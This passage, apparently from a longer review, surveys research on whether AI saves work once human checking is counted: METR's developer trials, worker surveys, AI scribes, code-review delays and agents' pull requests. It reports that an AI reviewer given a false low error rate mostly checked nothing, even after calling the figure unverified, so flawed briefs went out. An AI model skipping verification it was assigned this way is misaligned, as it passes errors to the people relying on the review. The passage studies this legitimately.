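Lijo tested part of the model in an experiment where an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was asked to check briefs containing nine figures from companies' financial filings. Some briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time and was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures would therefore take 27 minutes and save time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

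When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The model had predicted a gradual increase, but 96% of reviews covered either none of the nine figures or all of them. Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts had an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No brief did when the reviewer knew the true rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, trusting the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

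Lijo tested one AI model that followed costs written into its instructions, and collected no data on people. The paper's four main predictions are therefore untested on human reviewers: that checking time follows the logarithm of the error rate, that better models don't reduce the number of defects that get past review, that easier verification reduces both defects and total time, and that overtrust makes work faster but worse. The consultants' results fit the last prediction, but the consultants may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had no consequences for them. Lijo does cite some human evidence for the theory's starting point, a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes.

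### Why small differences change what workers do

Lijo's reviewer always gets an AI draft, but Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can refuse the AI's help. The worker chooses how much of the work to delegate and how carefully to check the AI's output, and redoes a task after finding an error. In making these choices, the worker weighs their own effort against their reward for success, but the organisation usually loses more from a failure than the worker does.

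Workers in this model do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it and accept the result without checking. They rarely mix doing and delegating, because if delegating one task is worth the effort, so is delegating the next identical one. A tiny change in ability can therefore switch all of a worker's tasks from one to the other at once.

In the researchers' illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and a success is worth 14 points more to the worker than a failure. Accepting the AI's output without checking it therefore lowers the worker's average payoff by 1.4 points. If doing the task by hand takes 1.2 points' worth of effort, that loss is larger than the effort saved, so a worker who is bad at checking does the task by hand.

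If the same worker gradually gets better at checking, nothing changes at first. Once they can catch about a quarter of the AI's errors with moderate effort, checking the AI's work becomes slightly more attractive than doing the task, and they delegate everything. Their success rate then drops from 75% to about 71.5%, despite their better checking, because they still miss most of the AI's errors.

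A better AI can have the same effect. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who accepts its output without checking loses only 0.7 points and saves 1.2. A poor checker who used to do the task by hand now passes on the AI's output unread, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This can happen even if the worker isn't lazy or mistaken about the AI. AI raises the quality of strong checkers' work, so in the model the gap between strong and poor checkers widens.

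Huang and colleagues find that the jumps become smoother if each additional bit of delegation burdens the worker more than the last, though the broad pattern remains. They also show how to fit the model to radiology data, using one clinician's results on 38 cases. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and got 15 cases entirely right, compared with 17 without it. A difference of two cases proves little, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

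If the model is right, team averages could hide opposite changes in different people. An organisation could also change the incentives. In the model, rewarding workers for checks the organisation can observe leads more of them to check and fewer to accept blindly, although the effect varies with ability.

### How many clean audits it takes to stop checking

Before dropping review, an organisation has to show that the agent's error rate is below the threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile. Lijo's rule for showing this uses a run of audits that find no defects. If an organisation audits 352 drafts and finds no defects, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of 352 clean drafts in a row. As a rule of thumb, the number of audits needed is three divided by the threshold.

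An organisation needs to audit more drafts when a missed defect would waste more time. If each one wasted 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold would fall to about 0.08% and the organisation would need around 3,600 clean audits. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, below the 0.85% threshold, could easily fail the test, because it has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. After finding a defect, the organisation would have to audit many more drafts to reach the same confidence.

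The audits must also cover the same kind of task that the organisation wants to stop checking. A clean record on invoices from regular suppliers is weak evidence that the agent will handle invoices from new ones correctly, and a major change to the underlying model makes earlier audits less reliable as evidence.

In Lijo's experiment, a smaller Claude model wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own. If the briefs count as independent, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the experiment's prices, checking was worth the money only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so about 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to justify dropping review. With a threshold of 0.85%, 140 would not have been enough. The AI reviewer checked every figure in a sample of 20 and corrected nothing. Drafting with the smaller model and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet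 write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

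## Whether workers save time once checking is counted

When workers say that an agent saved them an hour, they are guessing how long the task would have taken by hand. Researchers can avoid this guess by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI and comparing how long the two groups of tasks take. When the research organisation METR did this with programmers in early 2025, the programmers were slower with AI but believed they had been faster. AI tools have changed a great deal since, but the experiment is a good reason to be wary of workers' own estimates.

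### Timing programmers at work

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't look more productive by splitting the same work into more pieces.

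They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, usually with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor is a code editor with a chat window and an early agent that could search files, edit them and run commands. Much of this use was closer to working with an assistant than to handing over a task and coming back later.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, was 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

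The programmers logged their own hours, so the 19% figure also relies on self-reported data. But recording how long a task took is much easier than judging how long it would have taken under other conditions. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of AI.

Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings of the programmers at work. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent 9% of it reviewing or cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, checking takes about 11 of those 119 minutes. Without checking, the task would still take about 108 minutes, so checking explains only part of the slowdown. This calculation is rough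 because the researchers could use recordings of only 74 tasks. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they must have spent some of their prompting and waiting time on code they threw away.

The 19% includes the time programmers spent on changes after a colleague reviewed their work, but not the colleague's time. When using AI, the programmers produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so reviewers may have had more to read.

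Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. AI slowed programmers down more on tasks they knew well, and the researchers think it could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. This fits the limit on speedup described earlier, since an expert who can do a task quickly by hand has little time to save.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among programmers. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first experiment.

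| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR thinks AI probably saved these programmers more time than the estimates suggest, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much it saved.

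The main problem is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

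Leaving the tasks that AI speeds up most out of an experiment can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves ten minutes on each. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.5, or by 51%. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 8%.

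An independent reanalysis gives this explanation some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where programmers had expected AI to help substantially. Programmers apparently had some idea of where AI would save time, so the tasks they held back may well have offered larger savings. But even 12% is far less than the savings programmers tend to describe, and nobody timed the tasks they held back.

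Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task took. Suppose a programmer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent runs for 40 minutes in between. The task took 50 minutes, but it used only ten minutes of the programmer's time if they did something useful while waiting. If they were also supervising three other agents, they would have to remember how they had divided their attention among the four tasks. Some participants told METR they found this difficult. The problem is worst for people who run many agents at once, who may also be the ones saving the most time.

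METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped these programmers up. The time figures don't account for differences in the finished work. Some participants said that code quality, or the amount of documentation and testing, differed depending on whether they used AI.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop programmers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

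### What workers say they save

Surveys can include the AI enthusiasts who stayed out of METR's second experiment, because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, which would mean tasks took 67% less time.

METR also asked respondents how much more valuable their work had become. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Value can rise less than speed because people start doing things that weren't worth doing before. For example, METR describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project. That counts as a large gain in speed, although the researcher might never have built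 the dashboard without AI.

The threefold speedup is much larger than anything METR measured in its experiments. Newer tools and the tasks missing from the second experiment could explain part of the difference. The respondents were also different people, and only about 2% of those METR emailed replied, so people with strong views about AI may be overrepresented.

METR has some reasons to think that respondents also overestimated their gains. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first experiment was measuring a slowdown. Both findings could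 be right, because value is different from speed and the programmers in the experiment knew their projects unusually well.

Two surveys by software companies asked more directly about the work that AI creates. One is the Workday survey mentioned earlier (Workday, 2026), in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time that workers saved. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, money and AI agents, hired Hanover Research to survey 3,200 people in November 2025. All of them used AI and worked full time at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue, and half were managers at director level or above.

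Workday's full report, *Beyond Productivity*, treats the reported time savings as gross, with rework still to be subtracted. Respondents estimated the hours a week AI saved them and, separately, the hours they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output. The second total was about 37% of the first, so about 6.3 of every ten hours saved remained after rework.

The second question, however, was about poor AI output "received from others". The calculation therefore compares the time people save by using AI with the time they lose to other people's use of it, although Workday's press release describes the lost time as including verifying what AI tools produce, which sounds like people checking their own results. The comparison helps estimate the effect on a whole organisation, but it doesn't measure how long users spend checking their own AI's work or how long people spend reading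 output that turns out to be fine. Respondents may or may not have subtracted either of these when they estimated their savings.

In a separate Workday question about checking, 77% of the frequent users who reported the most rework said they checked AI output at least as rigorously as they check work done by people. This suggests that checking takes them considerable time, but Workday gives no figure in hours.

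The other survey comes closer to measuring it. For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. The survey ran in December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers include academics from several universities, but their Work AI Institute belongs to Glean, which sells AI tools for finding and using an organisation's internal information.

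The workers said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that they spent 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the report's term for the work of making AI usable. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* shows that the largest part of this work, 2.3 hours, is giving the AI background information. Supervising its output takes 2.2 hours and debugging takes 1.7, so checking and fixing take about four of the 6.4 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes botsitting as checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, which leaves out the time spent giving background information.

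Whether to subtract any of this from the 11 hours depends on whether workers had already done so when they answered. Hinds and colleagues treat the 11 hours as gross. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers, told the Los Angeles Times that most people don't realise how long they spend working on the tools to get the savings they report. Newport's *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken* summarises an interview in which Hinds said that workers don't count all of the time they spend waiting for agents. If they count some of it, they may have already subtracted part of the extra work.

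The survey also found that workers spent 27% of their AI time learning the tools and building agents. That is about 4.7 hours, based on the 6.4 hours (37%) spent botsitting. The table shows how much the answer could vary.

| What workers forgot to subtract from the 11 hours | Real saving per week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 hours |
| Supervising and debugging | 7.1 hours |
| All botsitting | 4.6 hours |
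| All botsitting, learning the tools and building agents | About zero |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because people should spend less time learning the tools as they get used to them, and an agent they build once may save time for months. But the survey can't show whether the saving is more than a working day or half that. Workers also estimated all of these hours from memory, and Glean has a commercial interest in one of the categories, because it sells a product meant to give AI the background information that workers say they spend the most time supplying.

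Workday estimates that employees it classes as "highly engaged" lose 1.5 weeks a year to fixing AI output, or a little over an hour a week. That is much less than the 6.4 hours a week Glean's respondents reported, but the two companies define the loss too differently for their figures to measure the same thing.

Some of the reported savings may also come from not checking. In the Work AI Index, 39% of workers said they sometimes delivered AI-assisted work that they hadn't fully checked. Like the second of Lijo's two analysts, they may be saving time by creating work for someone else. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported the weakest results. More time spent checking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI is working badly.

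### Clinics, where software keeps the time

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a note for the doctor to correct. Scribes are assistants rather than agents, since the doctor still conducts the visit and remains responsible for the note, but they are relevant here because they turn a writing task into a checking task. Electronic record systems can log how long doctors spend on each note, so researchers can measure that time without relying on anyone's memory.

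*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 238 doctors in 14 specialties, which ran from November 2024 to January 2025. One group could use a scribe called Nabla, another could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and the third worked as usual. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the third group. Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could be due to chance.

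The doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which lowers the average effect across all visits. Nabla cut the time spent on notes by about a third in the visits where doctors used it, assuming it had no effect on other visits and those notes would otherwise have taken as long as the rest. The same calculation for DAX gives only about 5%. Doctors reported that both tools "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, so the drafts could not safely be signed unread.

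Another randomised trial found a clearer saving. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, with no loss of note quality. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups start using the tool at different times, in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

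A comparison group matters because note-writing can get faster for reasons other than the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review of earlier research, describes a study of 3,442 doctors. Time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among those using a scribe, and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among those without one. The extra 12 seconds saved by the first group could be due to the scribe, and would add up to four minutes over a day of 20 visits. The larger savings in the review come from very small groups, such as twelve dermatologists who cut their daily documentation from about 90 minutes to 70.

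Saving time on notes does not always shorten the working day. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 clinicians at the University of Chicago who used an AI scribe with 478 similar clinicians who didn't. For each appointment, the users spent less time on notes and less time in the record system overall, but they did just as much documentation after hours. Their appointments were no shorter, and they saw no more patients in a month. They may have used the saved time for something else during the day, such as paying more attention to patients, but the time records don't show this. The study was not randomised, so the clinicians who chose to use a scribe may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

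*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that, in simulated primary care visits, clinicians spent 36.3% of a visit on documentation without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one. The researchers put this at a 69% reduction in documentation time. When they included the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing the draft, visits were still shorter on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The simulation therefore doesn't establish that the scribe saved time overall.

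Doctors often feel better with a scribe even when it saves them little time. In the trial of the two scribes, doctors with DAX rated their workload about 40 points lower on a 400-point scale than doctors without a scribe, although they spent about as long on their notes. They knew they had been given a new tool, which could have affected their answers, and the researchers say larger trials need to confirm the result. A bigger study, which compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians, found only modest reductions in documentation time. The study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that these reductions probably can't fully account for the fall in burnout that earlier studies had linked to scribes.

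Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing one, even if it takes as long. Some of the programmers in METR's first experiment said that working with AI took less effort. If people judge how long a task took partly by how hard it felt, they could honestly report saving time when they hadn't. They would still benefit from the reduced effort, but their employer would not gain any hours.

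## What happens to code review in software teams

METR's timing experiments measured the hours worked by programmers who used AI but not the hours their colleagues spent reviewing the changes. Records from code repositories and task trackers can fill part of this gap, because they show when a change arrived, when someone first responded and when the team merged it. Inside companies, changes now wait longer for approval than before teams adopted AI. But in public projects, maintainers often merge agents' pull requests faster than people's.

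### Waiting times inside companies

The largest reported slowdown comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed two years of records on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the median time in review was 441% longer, the median wait for a first review was 157% longer, the average pull request was 51% larger, and teams merged 31% more pull requests that neither a person nor an AI had reviewed.

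Faros takes these times from task trackers such as Jira, and they include waiting. Hands-on review time can hardly have grown as much. Monperrus uses a figure of 10 to 15% for the share of working hours that developers at large organisations spent on review before agents arrived. If reading each change took 5.4 times as long and developers merged 16% more changes, as Faros found, review would now take up 63 to 94% of their working hours. Yet they also completed 34% more tasks, so most of the extra time was probably waiting.

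The comparison isn't randomised either. AI use generally rose over the two years, so Faros is mostly comparing earlier quarters with later ones. A reorganisation or a new way of labelling tasks could therefore look like an effect of AI. Different figures may also describe different teams, because Faros includes any measure for which at least six companies supplied data. That might explain why incidents per pull request rose by 243% but monthly incidents by only 58%. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but Faros found that merges per developer rose.

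Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in this data without a person initiating them, so Faros is mostly measuring developers who write code with AI tools, including agents, and submit it themselves. Faros also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. Its *AI-generated code is creating a code review burden for senior engineers* recommends giving AI more information about a project before it writes code, and promotes the company's own way of doing this. The same page summarises the successor report, *The Speed Trap*, from the third quarter of 2026, as showing faster delivery while "review controls erode".

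Two older Faros figures are sometimes attributed to other organisations. In Faros' 2025 report, high AI adoption was associated with 98% more merged pull requests per developer and 91% longer review times, and Faros' *Lab vs. Reality* confirms the second figure. Hyrax (2026) credits both to LinearB, another company that measures software teams. Nor do they come from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Faros warns against treating its two reports as a trend, since they cover different companies.

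A study with a stronger design found a smaller slowdown. Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton used records from Jellyfish, another analytics company. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the November 2026 version of their paper, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The firms adopted agents at different times, which helps to separate the effect of agents from industry-wide changes.

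After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 36% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56%. Changes waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 59% longer. Lines of code rose by 44%, so the average pull request can't have grown much, and size explains little of the delay. In an October version of the paper, with data to March 2026, the average review process went from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

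These figures imply that queues grew. Under Little's law, the average number of items in a stable queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. If 36% more pull requests arrive and each takes 56% longer to get approved, about 2.1 times as many are awaiting approval at any moment (1.36 × 1.56).

Even with a longer review queue, developers could have spent less time on coding and review combined. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms' coding labour fell by 22.7% and their review labour rose by 43.4%. These changes would cancel out if review had previously taken about 34% of the combined time. If it had taken 15%, the combined time would have fallen by about 13%. If it had taken half, the combined time would have risen by about 10%.

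Finished work increased less than the amount of code did. Resolved tasks rose by 13.7%, a result Chen and Stratton call borderline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that gains in coding shrank before software reached users. They attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort in the rest of the process. In four app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total usage.

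LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) found that AI-generated pull requests waited 4.6 times as long for a reviewer as others did, and that those from agents waited 5.3 times as long as unassisted ones. But once a reviewer picked them up, AI-generated pull requests got through review twice as fast. According to a secondary account, baeseokjae's *LinearB 2026 Engineering Benchmarks*, the data are from 2025 and cover 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 organisations. In the headline, baeseokjae mistakes the 5.3-fold wait for a longer review.

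Quicker reviews save little time if most of them end in rejection. In LinearB's data, teams accepted 32.7% of AI-generated pull requests and 84.4% of manual ones, so reviewers would have to look at about 3.1 AI-generated pull requests for each one they accepted, compared with 1.2 manual ones. Even if each AI-generated pull request took half as long to review, they would spend about 29% more time per accepted change. This estimate is rough because reviewers may reject a hopeless change in seconds, and they don't spend all the time between pickup and decision reading.

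DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, concluded from nearly 5,000 survey responses that AI amplifies what an organisation already does well or badly. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the effect on delivery as higher throughput, often with lower stability where a team's foundations are weak. Faros disputes that strong foundations protect a team, because it saw the same deterioration in organisations with good engineering practices. DORA's results are consistent with growing review queues but don't measure them.

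### How carefully reviewers read

Reviewers with twice as much to approve could work longer, let the queue grow or read less closely. There are signs that reviewers at one company read less closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on how much AI its developers used. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

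The company got close to its target in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. Pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more features and bug fixes, so the extra ones weren't padding. But each reviewer was handling about twice as many. Automated reviewers came to cover more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved without leaving a comment.

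The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. That could mean reviewers had been commenting on things that didn't matter much, or that automated review made up for the lost attention. Even at a flat rate, the number of reversed changes grew with the volume of code.

In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, comments per pull request rose by 39%, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams with large amounts of AI code end up approving it with little scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

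AI wrote some of those comments, though. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports from the October version that comments per pull request had risen by 35% and that AI was writing 23% of review comments by March 2026. If the 35% includes AI's comments, people were writing only about 4% more per pull request than before (1.35 × 0.77 = 1.04). Human reviewers also sent back nearly twice as large a share of pull requests for correction, which is better evidence that people were still reading them.

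Averages like these can hide two kinds of reviewer. In *New trend*, a mid-2026 issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely reports that review load had become a leading concern among engineering managers. Directors started talking about it in January, when newer models began writing more and better code at most companies. Developers told Gergely about colleagues who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. Reviewers who still read as carefully as before feel overloaded by poor AI-written changes from colleagues.

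In response, Uber built a review inbox that estimates the risk of each change and directs attention to the risky ones, and Cloudflare and HubSpot built AI reviewers. Gergely regards these as experiments. However well AI reviewers work, they also give tired human reviewers something to defer to.

Surveys consistently indicate that the review load has grown, although companies with a commercial interest in the findings paid for most of them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development* reports a survey by Harness, a maker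 of software delivery tools, in which 81% of developers said they spent more time on code review after adopting AI.

Time spent reviewing doesn't guarantee that the review catches much. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) describes a survey of American technology leaders by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running programs. The leaders rated AI-generated code above their own staff's at the time of review, but most of their organisations had at least one production failure linked to the AI code in six months. Chen and Stratton's paper has no data on such failures, so the lack of extra bug reports doesn't rule them out.

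The pressure to approve faster will probably increase. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output grows by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger increase by raising the limit for automatic approval. Hiring more reviewers is hard because people who already know the code do 83% of reviews.

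### Agents' pull requests in public projects

The company figures mostly concern teams that use AI in many ways. But in public GitHub projects, researchers can isolate pull requests written by agents, because the agents often leave a recognisable label. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discussed them less, even per line changed.

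Their finding that unreviewed merges fell to about 14% by early 2026 doesn't hold everywhere. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent pull requests that public projects merged between May 7 and June 5, 2026, and found no human reviewer on 44.3% of them. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor. The median time to merge was 11 minutes for Codex and 4.3 hours for Cursor. The sample is small, especially for any single agent, and includes projects with as few as ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The two studies may also define a review differently.

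Quick merging might matter less if the code works well after merging. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people in popular public projects between December 2024 and July 2025, then followed the merged ones for 90 days. The merge rates in the table are calculated from Kraishan's counts.

| Author | Merged | Median lines changed | Reversed within 90 days |
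|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |

Only Codex's and Devin's reversal rates differed from people's by more than chance would explain. All the rates are far above the 0.6% and 0.8% that Toub reported at Microsoft, which may be partly because of how Kraishan identified reversals. Kraishan looked for later changes to a pull request's most-edited file and checked whether their descriptions mentioned a reversal, but some of those changes could have reversed somebody else's work on the same file. This matters less when comparing agents, unless some of them tend to work on files that are edited more often.

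Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews, the most of any agent. Claude Code's took a median of 12.6 hours to get a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents'. Kraishan suspects the size of Claude Code's pull requests caused the delay. These figures cover only pull requests with a recorded review, which were about half of Copilot's and 5% of Codex's.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about defects. It compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests in Python projects with the same number from people, and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. Its data run to November 2025 and come partly from the same collection as Kraishan's, so the two studies aren't independent. Developers mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined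 tasks, and projects tended to merge narrow changes more often than those that required a broad understanding of the code.

Figures for how quickly agents' work gets merged cover only accepted pull requests, so they leave out the time that maintainers, the people who look after public projects, spend rejecting others. TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time* reports a Linux Foundation study from October 2026 in which respondents described a quarter of pull requests as low-quality "AI slop".

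### How both pictures can be true

The studies don't all compare the same things.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faros | The same teams at low and high AI use | Median time in review up 441% |
| Chen and Stratton | Firms before and after adopting agents | Time to approval up 56% |
| LinearB | AI-generated and other pull requests | AI-generated ones wait 4.6 times as long, then get through review twice as fast |
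| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' and people's pull requests in public projects | Agents' get merged several times faster |

Agents' code changes can be approved faster than people's even as the average wait for approval rises. Suppose every change used to take ten hours to approve. After a team adopts agents, a quarter of its changes are small fixes written by agents, which take five hours to approve, and the rest take 20. The average wait has risen from ten hours to about 16.

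This doesn't explain why LinearB found long waits for AI-generated changes in particular. The most likely reason is a difference in who reviews the changes. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, 40.1% of agents' pull requests had no independent reviewer, compared with 21.5% of people's. Developers who approve their own agent's work don't have to wait, but where a company requires a colleague's approval, the colleague may put off reading a long change that its submitter is barely familiar with.

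Tasks in public projects also differ from those in companies. A volunteer can give an agent a small, self-contained bug and ignore everything else, but a company's developers also have to change old systems that other teams depend on. Evidence from public projects can therefore show that some agent work takes little effort to review, but not that a company's review load will fall.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

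Much of the waiting would be unnecessary if passing automated tests made a change good enough to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this with four maintainers from three public Python projects. The maintainers judged 296 AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade fixes for real software bugs. Nearly all the fixes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

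The maintainers also judged 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal about what is good enough. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests were still not fit to merge, compared with more than half before it.

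Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem.

The test put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, but METR also made it easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

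The five models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models are much stronger, and companies merge a great deal of the code these models write. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and reversals did not become more common.

But these results are for code that people had already worked on. Toub's team at Microsoft, for example, worked on about half of the agent's changes it merged. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers sent back a larger share of changes than before agents arrived. The newer evidence suggests that agents' code lasts about as well as people's once it is merged, but that getting it merged still takes considerable human effort.

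## What happens to staff who supervise customer service agents

Customers in a live chat expect an answer within seconds, so someone who supervises a customer service agent can't leave the checking for later, as a code reviewer can. They have to notice trouble and step in during the conversation, often while dealing with other customers. The best evidence on how this affects their work comes from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned some workers in a group to supervise an agent, while the rest carried on as before.

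### How the Alibaba experiment worked

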